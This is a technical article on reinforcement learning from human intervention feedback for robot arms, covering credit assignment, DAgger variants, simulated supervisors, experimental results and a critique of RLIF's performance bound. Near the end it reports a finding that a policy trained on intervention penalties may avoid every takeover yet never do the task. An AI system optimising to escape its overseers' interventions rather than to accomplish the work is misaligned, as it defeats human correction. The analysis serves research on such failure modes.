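# Penalising human intervention in reinforcement learning: RLIF and the credit-assignment problem

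## Learning by trial and error while a human can take over

Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) trains a robot using the moments when a person interrupts it. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, describe it as a cross between reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error, and imitation learning, in which it copies a person. The robot receives a reward of minus one for the step before each interruption and zero for every other step. What the robot learns depends on how reinforcement learning passes a reward back to earlier actions, and on what people do when they step in.

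In one test, a robot arm with seven joints has to fit a peg into a hole of matching shape, with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using images from two cameras near its gripper. The arm receives ten commands a second, and each attempt (an episode) lasts at most 50 commands, or five seconds. An operator watches and can take control from the robot's program by touching a 3D mouse, a desktop controller that senses pushes and twists in every direction. The program regains control when the operator lets go.

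### States, rewards and the critic

A reinforcement learner works in steps. At each step, the program receives a state, which is all the information it has for choosing an action. Here, the state is the latest camera images and the position of the arm. The program picks an action, a small motion of the gripper, then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next state. The rule it uses to choose an action in each state is its policy, usually written π.

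The reward can be very plain. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system that trains arms on similar insertion jobs. They typically collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, train a classifier on them, and let the classifier hand out a positive reward when the job is finished and zero at all other times. A reward of this kind, for the task itself, is a task reward. (The 2023 peg experiment had none, since the whole idea of RLIF is to do without one. But a reward of 1 for a peg in its hole makes the arithmetic easy to follow.)

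A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives k steps in the future is worth γ^k now. The learner tries to find a policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of future rewards.

Under a success-only reward, nearly every step of an episode earns zero, and the learner needs some way of telling a promising zero from a hopeless one. The critic does this job. It is a learned function Q(s, a) that estimates the discounted future reward after action a in state s. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, set out the version for continuous actions such as motor commands, and its core is a single line. For a step that began in state s with action a, earned reward r and led to state s', the learner moves Q(s, a) towards the target

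r + γQ(s', π(s')).

The critic updates its estimate toward the reward from the step just taken plus the discounted value it currently gives to the next state if the policy acts there. Updating one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping.

In the last three steps of a successful insertion, the arm lowers the peg, slides it over the opening, and pushes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the critic starts at zero everywhere.

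- The push earns 1 and ends the episode, so there is no future to add. Its target is 1.
- Once the critic holds that value, the target for the slide becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
- The target for lowering the peg then becomes 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The reward's effect has moved back two steps, although neither step produced a reward. In the worst order of updates, it moves back only one step per round, so a long episode needs many rounds. The target also assumes that the policy would choose the good action in the next state. If the policy would choose a different action, the target uses the critic's value for that action instead. The experiments in *RLIF* used a discount of 0.99, at which a success on step 50 is still worth about 0.61 at step 1.

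After each round of critic updates, the learner adjusts the policy towards actions that the critic estimates have higher Q values. An error in those estimates therefore affects the robot's behaviour.

### Credit assignment

The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a later reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace it to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and argue that the field still lacks an agreed mathematical definition of credit. They illustrate the problem with a small maze in which only the first move determines whether the agent reaches the reward, even though later moves are closer to the reward in time.

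The numbers 1, 0.9 and 0.81 have this weakness because they depend only on how near each step was to the reward, not on whether the step helped. If the arm had lowered the peg clumsily and still succeeded, the clumsy motion would also have received 0.81. The critic can correct this only by comparing where different actions from similar states led, and it does so once it has enough varied experience. A robot that runs for an hour or two on a bench gets much less experience than a simulated one, so misplaced credit can persist for much of that time.

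### Learning from steps that the policy did not choose

When the operator steers, the record contains actions that the policy did not choose. The one-step update can still use them because it needs only the state, the action, the reward and the next state, which describe what happened regardless of who chose the action. As Lillicrap and colleagues explain, this makes off-policy learning possible, which means learning the value of one policy from steps that a different policy generated.

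It also lets the learner keep old data. A replay buffer stores past steps from both the robot and the human, and the learner trains on random batches of them. Consecutive steps in an episode are similar, so sampling at random makes neural network training more stable. HIL-SERL has two buffers. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects everything that happens during training. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer. Luo and colleagues put the operator's steps into both buffers and the robot's own steps only into the second, so human actions make up a larger share of the training batches than of the collected data.

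### Copying, and why errors compound

Imitation learning uses neither a reward nor a critic. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a person demonstrates the task several times, and a program learns to predict the person's action from the state, much as it might learn to label photographs.

The robot's actions determine which states it meets next. A skilled operator brings the peg down over the middle of the hole every time, so the demonstrations contain few states in which the peg sits four millimetres to the left. A small error can put the robot in such a state, where it has little to copy and its next error is likely to be bigger. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound. If a policy errs with probability ε per step in the expert's states, and the loss per step is at most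 1, its total loss over an episode of T steps can exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. The T² arises because an error can occur at any of T steps and affect up to T steps afterwards. For a 50-step insertion and an error rate of one in a hundred, the bound is 25, half the maximum possible loss of 50.

The problem can be worse when actions are continuous, as motor commands are. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that on some such tasks the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even if the expert is simple and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The result applies to smooth, simple policies that learn from demonstrations alone. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this growth, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states. The result explains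 why so much effort has gone into showing the learner its own mistakes, but it doesn't prove that cloning fails at peg insertion.

### DAgger and HG-DAgger

The best-known answer is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced. It starts with a policy cloned from ordinary demonstrations. The policy runs, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action they would have taken. The learner adds these pairs to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the off-centre peg positions that this robot produces, each paired with the right correction.

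With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to about uTε plus a constant, where ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner's own policies visit. The factor u is the extra cost of a single wrong action if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. With u = 1, the extra cost in the peg example is 0.5, compared with 25 for cloning. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode, for example by making the peg fall out of the gripper, u can be as large as T and the advantage over cloning disappears.

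Labelling is awkward for a person. The operator would have to watch the arm grind against the rim and state, ten times a second, what they would do if they were in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by reacting to the effects of their own steering, and that labelling without control removes this feedback. A variant of DAgger executes the expert's action on a random share of steps, but control then switches back and forth at random between human and machine, and the controls feel laggy.

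Their alternative, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), lets the person decide when to take over. The policy runs until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe region, then the human takes uninterrupted control, steers back to safety and hands control back. The program records state and action pairs only while the human is in charge, and the next policy trains on those pairs together with the earlier data. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a driving task that involved weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. All the methods began from a policy cloned on 10,000 human actions, then had five further rounds of up to 2,000 each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning, on both collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, and Kelly and colleagues hypothesise that the laggy controls were the cause. They also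 warn that their method is unsuitable where a person cannot spot danger and react quickly. HG-DAgger remains a common baseline. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, includes it in a comparison on five tasks with a real arm, where an operator makes corrections with a 3D mouse.

### One episode with a takeover

An intervention is any human interruption of the robot. It can be just an emergency stop or a takeover, in which the human steers for some steps and then hands control back. *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes what usually happens when a gear gets stuck during insertion: the human sees the jam, steers with the mouse, and lets go once they judge that the robot can continue. Here is an invented episode with the peg.

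| Steps | In control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | Policy | The arm carries the peg towards the hole |
| 20 | Policy | A sideways command leaves the peg 4 mm off centre |
| 21–29 | Policy | The peg presses on the rim and goes nowhere |
| 30–37 | Operator | The operator lifts the peg, centres it and lets go of the mouse |
| 38–44 | Policy | The arm lowers the peg, which goes in at step 44 |

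The mistake happened at step 20, and the operator touched the mouse a second later, at step 30. The pre-intervention segment is the robot's own steps shortly before an intervention, here roughly steps 20 to 29. The segment contains the mistake in this episode, but it might not in another if the mistake came earlier or the operator intervened only out of nervousness.

The record holds three pieces of evidence: when the operator stepped in, what the operator then did, and how the episode ended. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the first two separately. One function gives the probability that the person intervenes, given the last few states and actions, and another gives the action the person takes once in control. Separating them matters because people can be good at one and poor at the other. For example, it is often easier to see that a peg has jammed than to free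 it smoothly with a mouse. *Res-HIL* (2026) also separates the two in training, using the timing of interventions to shape the reward and the human's actions as direct examples to copy.

HG-DAgger learns from the operator's actions. Of these 44 steps, it keeps only steps 30 to 37 and treats each of those eight actions as the right one for its state. It discards the other 36 steps, including step 20. Under plain DAgger, the operator would have been asked for a better action at step 20, but HG-DAgger has no label there because nobody was steering. The new data therefore show how to get out of a jam but not how to avoid one. Luo and colleagues make the same point in *RLIF* with the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake late, when it should have learned to stay out of that situation.

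HG-DAgger ignores how the episode ends. If the peg had slipped from the gripper at step 40, HG-DAgger would have stored the same eight pairs and treated them the same way. The timing of the takeover determines which steps the program records. Kelly and colleagues also log how uncertain the policy was at each takeover, to estimate afterwards where the finished policy is risky. But the policy never trains on the fact that someone felt the need to step in.

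HIL-SERL uses a task reward and trains on all 44 steps, so its critic can carry the value of the success at step 44 back to earlier steps. On inserting a memory card into its slot, the study's closest task to the peg example, Luo and colleagues report success in every evaluation trial after an hour and a half of training, against 29 per cent for an imitation policy with a comparable amount of human data. The comparison is not quite even, since the reinforcement learner also had the reward and its own practice to learn from. But HIL-SERL attaches no reward to the touch of the mouse at step 30, which is the signal RLIF trains on.

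## How RLIF turns an intervention into a reward

When the operator touches the mouse at step 30, that is evidence that something has already gone wrong. Several earlier systems trained on this kind of evidence, and their designers interpreted it in different ways.

### Earlier uses of the signal

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn Atari games without a single catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, such as running into the coyote in Road Runner, the person blocked it, sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the reward for that step with an intervention penalty, a negative reward given because of an intervention. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then did the blocking for the rest of training. The agents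 had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate was 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

Credit assignment was easy in this set-up. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the blocked action was itself the mistake. They contrast this with losing a point in Pong, where the critical error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The agent also kept the game's score as a task reward, so the penalty only had to rule out a few actions.

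They also tried penalising actions without blocking them. Catastrophes became much rarer but never stopped, even though in Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode. In Pong, they traced the problem to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to stay out of the forbidden zone, it saw no new examples of the penalty, while training on everything else kept changing the network. The probability of the forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. RLIF could have the same weakness, since its penalties also become rarer as the agent improves. It keeps old penalised steps in a replay buffer, which should make forgetting less likely, but nobody has isolated that effect in RLIF's experiments.

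Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *LaND*, used no task reward. Their small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. When the robot hit something or headed into the street or a driveway, the person switched off its autonomy, steered it back and switched the autonomy on again. Kahn and colleagues reasoned that a robot that avoids these disengagements is doing its job, so nobody has to define the job for it. They collected 17.4 km of data, with 1,926 disengagements, in six hours of driving. They then trained a neural network to take a camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands and predict the probability of a disengagement at each command. The robot followed the sequence with the lowest total probability. On 2.3 km of new pavement, it averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, against 13.4 for behavioural cloning.

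Kahn and colleagues compared their method with a reinforcement learner that already used RLIF's reward values, −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. It averaged 2.0 metres. This is limited evidence about the reward, because the result also depends on the learner. That was the 2015 algorithm of Lillicrap and colleagues, trained on the same recordings as the other methods and using images compressed by another network. Kahn and colleagues also report that they could not reproduce the original version of this baseline exactly. The result does show that the labels alone don't guarantee a useful policy.

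Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, also drew information from the times when nobody intervened. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car and sorted its steps into three groups:

- The car's own steps count as good enough if the human let them pass.
- The car's last 15 steps before a takeover count as bad.
- The human's steps count as examples to copy.

The program fits a cost function to these labels. The function must assign good-enough steps a cost below a threshold and bad steps a cost above it, and it must assign the human's action a lower cost than any alternative in the same state. The program does not bootstrap, because a step's label depends only on its position relative to a takeover. The figure of 15 comes from the car's controller, which plans 15 steps ahead, so by the time the human takes over, the car has usually been heading for trouble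 for about 15 steps.

With Spencer and colleagues' method, the real car needed 311 steps of human control before it reliably avoided collisions on a sharp right turn. With HG-DAgger it needed only 223, but the finished policy weaved and jerked. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which was mostly abrupt recovery manoeuvres. They also prove that the good and bad labels alone are enough to learn a policy that avoids bad steps nearly as well as possible, even if the human only ever presses a stop button.

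*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) instead treats the intervention signal as an implicit reward that decides how heavily each recorded action counts when a policy learns to copy it. The method is based on the observation that people tend to step in when a robot arm has trouble entering a bottleneck, such as a narrow opening, and hand back control once the arm is through.

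### The algorithm, line by line

RLIF uses the same rewards of −1 and 0 as the failed baseline in *LaND* and collects data through takeovers, as HG-DAgger does. It needs a policy, a supervisor and a dataset D, which may already contain recorded episodes. The supervisor is the person, or the program standing in for one, who watches the agent and decides when to intervene. The algorithm then repeats four operations.

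1. Train the policy on D by reinforcement learning.
2. Run the policy while the supervisor watches.
3. At each time t, check whether the supervisor intervenes. If so, store the previous transition, (s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, s_t), with a reward of −1. If not, store the same transition with a reward of 0.
4. Add the new transitions to D.

A transition consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed. The label goes on the previous transition because the supervisor reacts to state s_t, which action a_{t−1} produced. The penalty therefore falls on the agent's last action before the supervisor stepped in.

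When a takeover lasts several steps, RLIF penalises only its onset. The pseudocode alone could be read as counting every step of a takeover as an intervention, which would also give −1 to nearly all the human's steps. But in the description of the robot experiments, Luo and colleagues mark only one transition as negative, the one before the operator touches the mouse. *UniIntervene++* (2026) likewise describes the method as giving a negative reward for the onset of an intervention.

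In the peg episode, the reward is −1 at step 29, when the peg was already stuck on the rim. It is 0 at the other 43 steps, including step 20, where the arm went off centre, and step 44, where the peg went in. The learner can assign blame to step 20 only through bootstrapping.

The human's steps get 0 because no new intervention follows them, however well or badly the human steers. If the operator lifts the peg clumsily at step 31, that step earns the same 0 as a graceful one. Because 0 is the highest reward available, no step can earn more than a human one. The analysis in *RLIF*, including its performance bound, depends on the matching assumption that the supervisor would never interrupt their own way of acting.

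With these rewards, the critic has a simple meaning:

Q(s, a) = −(expected discounted number of interventions after action a in state s).

An intervention immediately after the action counts in full, and one that comes k steps later is weighted by γ^k. A value of 0 means that the critic predicts no more interventions, and a policy that maximises Q leads the supervisor to intervene as rarely and as late as possible. The formula has no term for the task itself, such as inserting a peg into a hole, so the agent can learn about the task only from when the supervisor intervenes and from the recorded steps it trains on.

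RLIF stores every transition, whether the agent or the human chose the action, so all 44 steps of the peg episode go into the dataset. Luo and colleagues also fill the buffer in advance with recorded episodes and label every step in them 0. The robot experiments used five trajectories that they describe as suboptimal, while the simulated tasks used 10 or 50 trajectories from standard expert datasets.

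### Why RLPD is the learner

The learning algorithm has to be off-policy because the buffer mixes the agent's old and new steps with those of a human who may steer badly. It also has to improve quickly because each new episode takes a person's time.

Luo and colleagues chose RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), a 2023 method that trains a policy and critics together. It can make several rounds of updates for each new step it collects, with four on the robot arm and up to fifteen in simulation. It also trains several critics at once and normalises the signals inside each network, which helps to stop the critics from giving far too high a value to actions that are rare in the data. RLIF changes only the rewards in the data, not RLPD itself, so in principle another off-policy learner could take RLPD's place.

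In practice, the replacement can lower performance substantially. Luo and colleagues reran the simulated tasks with the same kind of supervisor but used IQL (implicit Q-learning), a method built for learning from fixed datasets. The average score fell from 108.5 to 26.9 on the Hopper task, and from 103.8 to 38.5 and 77.8 to 43.3 on the other two. Together with the 2.0 metres in *LaND*, this suggests that much of RLIF's success depends on a learner that works well with such data.

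### A supervisor who judges better than they steer

The argument for training on the timing of interventions is that mistakes, like the jammed peg, are often easier to spot than to correct. DAgger and HG-DAgger need the human's actions to be close to optimal. RLIF makes the weaker assumption that the supervisor is more likely to step in when the agent is doing badly.

To test this under control, Luo and colleagues built a simulated supervisor whose steering and judgement are separate. It steers with a policy π_exp. It judges with a reference value function Q_ref, which estimates how much task reward would follow an action if a reference policy acted from then on. The supervisor compares the agent's proposed action π(s) with its own, and intervenes with probability

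- β, if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ
- 1 − β, otherwise.

The margin δ is the supervisor's tolerance. With a small δ, the supervisor objects to slight faults, and with a large one only to serious ones. The probability β measures the supervisor's reliability, and Luo and colleagues set it to a value such as 0.95. At that value, the supervisor misses about one bad action in twenty and interrupts about one acceptable action in twenty. Even an agent with faultless actions therefore receives an average reward of −0.05 per step, compared with −0.95 for one whose every action falls short by more than the margin.

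In the experiments, a relative threshold worked well in place of a fixed margin. The supervisor intervenes if α × Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) is greater than Q_ref(s, π(s)), with α around 0.97. If the supervisor's own action has a value of 100, it intervenes when the agent's action is valued at 96 but not at 98.

The agent has no access to Q_ref or the task reward on which it is based. It receives only rewards of −1 and 0, and the actions the supervisor takes after taking control.

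### Results in simulation

In the smallest test, the agent has to cross a grid of 36 squares from one corner to the opposite one. A hidden reward makes one route much better than the rest. Luo and colleagues used value iteration, which computes a value for every square without a neural network. With five intervention episodes per round, the learned policy came to match the best one along the route. The learned values differed from the true ones, as expected, because the critic was trained on interventions rather than task reward. The test shows that intervention labels can be enough to learn a good policy when there is no approximation error.

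The larger tests use three standard simulated tasks. In Pen, a robot hand with 24 joint movements turns a pen to a randomly chosen target pose, and the score is the percentage of successes. In Walker2d, a two-legged figure walks forward, and in Hopper, a one-legged figure hops. Scores on these two tasks are scaled so that 100 matches a reference expert. Each run had 100 rounds of five episodes. Luo and colleagues trained supervisors at three skill levels for each task and used the same supervisors for every method.

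| Task | Supervisor's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, random interventions | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 78.1 |
| Pen | 40 | 80.9 | 34.1 | 60.0 | 29.3 | 35.7 |
| Pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 9.5 | 8.9 |
| Walker2d | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 112.7 | 57.9 |
| Walker2d | 70 | 99.7 | 75.6 | 44.8 | 69.7 | 20.5 |
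| Walker2d | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 12.4 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 86.9 | 70.6 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108.4 | 103.9 | 40.7 | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 19.5 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger is largest when the supervisor is least skilled. On Hopper, with a supervisor who scores 15, RLIF produces an agent that scores 108, while both forms of HG-DAgger end near 25. With a skilled supervisor the advantage is small, and on Walker2d HG-DAgger with random takeovers scores slightly higher than RLIF, though the difference is smaller than the spread between runs. On the Pen task, Luo and colleagues also found that interventions became rarer as the success rate rose, as expected if the penalty helps the agent learn the task.

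The RLIF paper says its method scores two to three times as high as the best DAgger variant. Averaged over the three supervisors on each task, the lead is smaller but still clear, with ratios of 1.4 on Pen, 1.5 on Walker2d and 2.1 on Hopper.

The comparison also favours RLIF in how the supervisor decides when to intervene. RLIF's supervisor uses Q_ref, which on Walker2d, at least, came from an expert who scored 110. The supervisor for the imitation methods intervened either at random or when the agent's action differed from its own by more than a threshold. So under RLIF, the "20 per cent supervisor" on Walker2d acts poorly but has excellent judgement about when to intervene, while HG-DAgger doesn't use that judgement. RLIF was designed for this situation, and the table shows how much it can gain there, but not how often real supervisors are like this.

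It is also puzzling that the agents outperformed their supervisors by so much. The simulated supervisor intervenes only when its own action would be better by the margin. It would therefore interrupt an exact copy of itself only by false alarm, so an agent that scored 20 on Walker2d by acting just like its supervisor would get little training signal to improve. Yet the agents reached 103. Part of the explanation may be the recordings in the buffer at the start, 10 expert episodes for Walker2d and 50 each for Pen and Hopper. All their steps carry the maximum reward of 0, so they give the critic examples of good behaviour that leads to no penalty. This is an inference, since none of the runs on the three tasks began with an empty buffer. The DAgger variants trained on the same recordings beforehand, so the recordings can't explain RLIF's lead by themselves, but they make it harder to tell how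 much of the final score came from the interventions.

### Results on a real arm

Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise the real arm from the peg example. On peg insertion, the arm succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds of interaction, which took 20 minutes including resets, computation and planned stops. On the second task, hooking a piece of cloth and pulling it open, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds.

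The cloth task shows why a method without a task reward is useful. It is hard to write a program that recognises an unfolded cloth from a camera image and scores partial progress, but a person can see straight away when the hook has missed.

Twenty trials leave some uncertainty, because an arm with a true success rate of 86 per cent would still succeed 20 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. Each attempt at the two tasks lasts at most five seconds, so an intervention always comes soon after the mistake that caused it. The random-intervention control exists only for the simulated tasks. The arm learned quickly from five imperfect demonstrations, a person's corrections and the penalty, but the result doesn't show what each contributed.

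### What random interventions teach

Random interventions are the natural control for RLIF's central claim. If a supervisor steps in at times unrelated to the agent's mistakes, the timing carries no information about the task, so one might expect the agent to learn very little.

With random interventions, RLIF did badly on Pen, averaging 35.1 over the three supervisors against 54.1 for behavioural cloning. But it averaged 90.9 on Hopper, better than cloning (64.8) and every DAgger variant, and 67.1 on Walker2d. The runs varied a great deal, by about 50 points for the middle supervisor on Walker2d, but the Hopper result is too good to dismiss as noise. Luo and colleagues stress that RLIF does better with informed interventions than with random ones, which is true on all three tasks, but they don't explain why random interventions work at all.

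A likely explanation is that random penalties still separate the agent's steps from the human's, though this is an inference they did not test. The step just before an intervention is always the agent's, so only the agent's steps can earn −1. In the lightest of the random schedules, the agent acts for one to ten steps between takeovers, and roughly one in five or six of its steps earns −1. In the heaviest, it acts for only one or two steps between takeovers, and about two in three earn −1. The human's steps always earn 0, so acting like the agent earns less on average than acting like the human, whatever the state.

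A learner that maximises such a reward will tend to imitate the human. SQIL, a 2019 imitation method by Reddy, Dragan and Levine, is designed to do this. It runs ordinary reinforcement learning but gives demonstrated steps a higher reward than the agent's own, regardless of whether a step was good.

The Walker2d results fit this explanation closely. If random penalties amount to imitation, the agent should end up about as good as the supervisor it imitates. Supervisors scoring 110, 70 and 20 produced agents scoring 106.5, 75.6 and 19.1. HG-DAgger, which only imitates, scored 112.7, 69.7 and 19.7 with random takeovers.

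Hopper fits less well, because the agent scored 75.1 with a supervisor who scores 15. It might have been imitating the 50 expert episodes in its starting buffer, whose rewards are also all zero. Walker2d started with only 10 such episodes. But Pen also started with 50, and random interventions did worse than cloning there. A direct test would put random penalties on human steps as often as on the agent's. If the scores then fell sharply, that would show that the earlier results depended on penalising the agent's steps more often than the human's.

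Some of RLIF's performance in the main results could also come from imitation rather than from avoiding mistakes, because informed penalties, like random ones, fall only on the agent's steps. On Walker2d with the weakest supervisor, random interventions score 19.1 and informed ones 102.9, so imitation can't explain much. On Hopper with the middle supervisor, the scores are 103.9 and 108.4, so the timing of the interventions adds almost nothing.

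### When the supervisor judges badly

Random timing removes all the information in an intervention. In experiments on Walker2d, Luo and colleagues also degraded that information by training Q_ref on data from weaker experts.

| Supervisor's own score | Q_ref from a 10% expert | Q_ref from a 60% expert | Q_ref from a 110% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 109.0 |
| 40 (70 in the main results) | 38.8 | 71.2 | 99.7 |
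| 20 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 102.9 |

The middle supervisor has a score of 40 here and 70 in the main results, but the agent's score and spread are identical in both. The results almost certainly come from the same runs, so one of the supervisor scores must be mislabelled. The conclusions below don't depend on which one is correct.

The supervisor's judgement about when to intervene affects the agent's score far more than the supervisor's steering skill does. With the best Q_ref, replacing the most skilled supervisor with the least skilled lowers the score by 6 points. With the least skilled supervisor, replacing the best Q_ref with the worst lowers it by 69 points, from 102.9 to 33.6. This strongly supports the idea that the agent can learn more from the decision to intervene than from the correction. It also means that RLIF replaces the demanding assumption that the supervisor steers well with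 another, that the supervisor judges well when to intervene.

Interventions based on bad judgement may even be worse than random ones. With the supervisor who scores 110, random interventions gave 106.5, while the worst Q_ref gave 78.9. With the middle supervisor, the scores were 75.6 and 38.8. The worst Q_ref did better only with the weakest supervisor, scoring 33.6 against 19.1. The spreads are so wide, up to 50 points, that the ranking could change with more runs. A plausible reason for the ranking is that random penalties fall equally on the agent's good and bad actions, so over many episodes they don't favour either. A supervisor with a consistently wrong idea of the task keeps penalising some good actions, and the agent learns to avoid them.

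## Avoiding interventions and doing the task

Suppose credit assignment were perfect. With unlimited data and an exact critic, the learner would find a policy that minimises the penalty. In the peg example, the critic would trace the takeover at step 30 back to the sideways command at step 20. The policy still might not insert the peg, because the penalty reflects only what the supervisor objects to.

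Luo and colleagues prove that in this ideal case RLIF's policy is nearly as good at the task as the standard the supervisor judges it by. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) shows that the policy may avoid every intervention and never do the task. Both results hold, because they assume different supervisors.

### A bound on the shortfall

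Let V^π(μ) be the value of policy π, meaning the discounted task reward it collects on average when μ is the distribution of starting states. V*(μ) is the highest value that any policy can reach, and a policy's shortfall is V*(μ) − V^π(μ). The bound compares the learned policy π̃ with π_exp, the policy of the supervisor (the "expert"), and with π_ref, the reference policy behind Q_ref. Theorem 6.3 in *RLIF* is

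V*(μ) − V^π̃(μ) ≤ min{V*(μ) − V^ref(μ), V*(μ) − V^exp(μ)} + δε/(1 − γ).

The learned policy's shortfall is at most the smaller of the other two shortfalls, plus a term that depends on δ and ε. δ is the supervisor's tolerance. ε is the share of the learned policy's steps on which its action differs from the expert's, or the share on which it differs from the reference policy's, whichever is larger.

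The analysis assumes a task reward between 0 and 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99, values range from 0 to 100. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, the extra term is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 1.0. If the reference policy falls 5 points short of the best policy and the expert falls 8 points short, the learned policy falls at most 5 + 1 = 6 points short.

In their proof, Luo and colleagues set the reward to 1 for each step without an intervention and 0 for each step with one, which for convenience adds the same constant to every reward. If the supervisor's reliability β is above 0.5, acceptable actions draw fewer interventions than bad ones, so the agent gets the most reward by choosing acceptable actions in every state. An acceptable action is worth at most δ less than the reference policy's action. The agent incurs this loss on a share ε of its steps, and under discounting the whole future counts as 1/(1 − γ)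 steps, here 100.

Luo and colleagues give an example in which the learned policy does as badly as the bound allows. There is one state, where one action gives a reward of 1 and another gives 0. Suppose the reference policy chooses the rewarded action 90 per cent of the time, for a value of 90. With δ = 0.05, the supervisor accepts an agent that chooses it 85 per cent of the time, for a value of 85. (The published calculation places the agent δ above the reference policy instead of below it. This must be a slip, because the agent would then do better than the reference.) Both policies earn the same intervention reward, so that reward gives the agent no incentive to improve from 85 to 90.

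The extra term is small only if the supervisor is very strict. A tolerance of 0.05 is a twentieth of the maximum reward for a single step. In RLIF's simulations, the supervisor accepted actions worth up to 3 per cent less than its own, which means a δ of 3 near the top of the 100-point scale. With ε still at 0.2, the extra term becomes 60 points. An ε of 0.2 is also low for a robot arm. Motor commands vary continuously, so two policies almost never choose exactly the same one, and ε is close to 1. The theorem therefore can't explain RLIF's high scores in simulation.

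Luo and colleagues also derive a bound for DAgger, which uses the expert's shortfall instead of the smaller of the two shortfalls. They conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but this doesn't follow, because a method with a smaller upper bound on its shortfall can still have the larger shortfall. The DAgger bound is also defined for a policy that maximises the intervention reward, which DAgger doesn't do. The two bounds therefore compare RLIF under a supervisor who has a separate reference policy with RLIF under one who judges only by their own policy.

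Luo and colleagues prove that, for a task with S distinct states, some algorithm can come within κ of the highest intervention reward in a number of steps that grows as SC/((1 − γ)³κ²), ignoring logarithmic factors. C is large if the expert seldom visits states that the best policy visits often. At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ alone is a million. The proof also uses a different algorithm from RLPD, so it gives little idea of how long a real arm would need to train.

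### What the supervisor has to do

The inequality in the proof has to hold in every state. Wherever the agent makes a mistake that lowers the expected return by more than δ, the supervisor must be more likely to intervene than after an acceptable action.

This allows for a careless supervisor, as long as they are equally careless throughout the task. With β = 0.6, the supervisor misses 40 per cent of bad actions and interrupts 40 per cent of acceptable ones, but with unlimited data the optimal policy is the same as for β = 0.95. A supervisor who watches the hole closely but ignores the approach to it breaks the assumption. The agent can then make mistakes on the approach without penalty, unless they lead to trouble later.

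The supervisor in the proof is also stricter than the one in the experiments, which compared the agent's action only with π_exp's under Q_ref. In the proof, the supervisor objects if the agent's action falls more than δ short of either the reference policy's action, measured by the reference policy's value function, or the expert's action, measured by the expert's own value function. An agent that copied a clumsy expert would satisfy the supervisor in the experiments but might not satisfy the one in the proof.

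Luo and colleagues further assume that the supervisor would never object to either π_exp or π_ref, so the expert's action can never be more than δ worse than the reference policy's. By the argument used in the proof, the expert's value can then be at most δ/(1 − γ) below the reference policy's, which is 5 points when δ = 0.05. RLIF was meant for people who judge actions well but perform the task badly. At a strict tolerance, the theorem covers these people only if they perform the task almost as well as they judge it. A larger δ allows a wider gap between the two skills, but the extra term grows in proportion to δ.

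### The minimal-intervention face

An appendix to *RLIF* shows that any policy that is optimal for the intervention reward at one tolerance δ remains optimal at a looser one. More policies are therefore tied as optimal under a lenient supervisor, whose δ is large, and the reward gives no basis for choosing among them.

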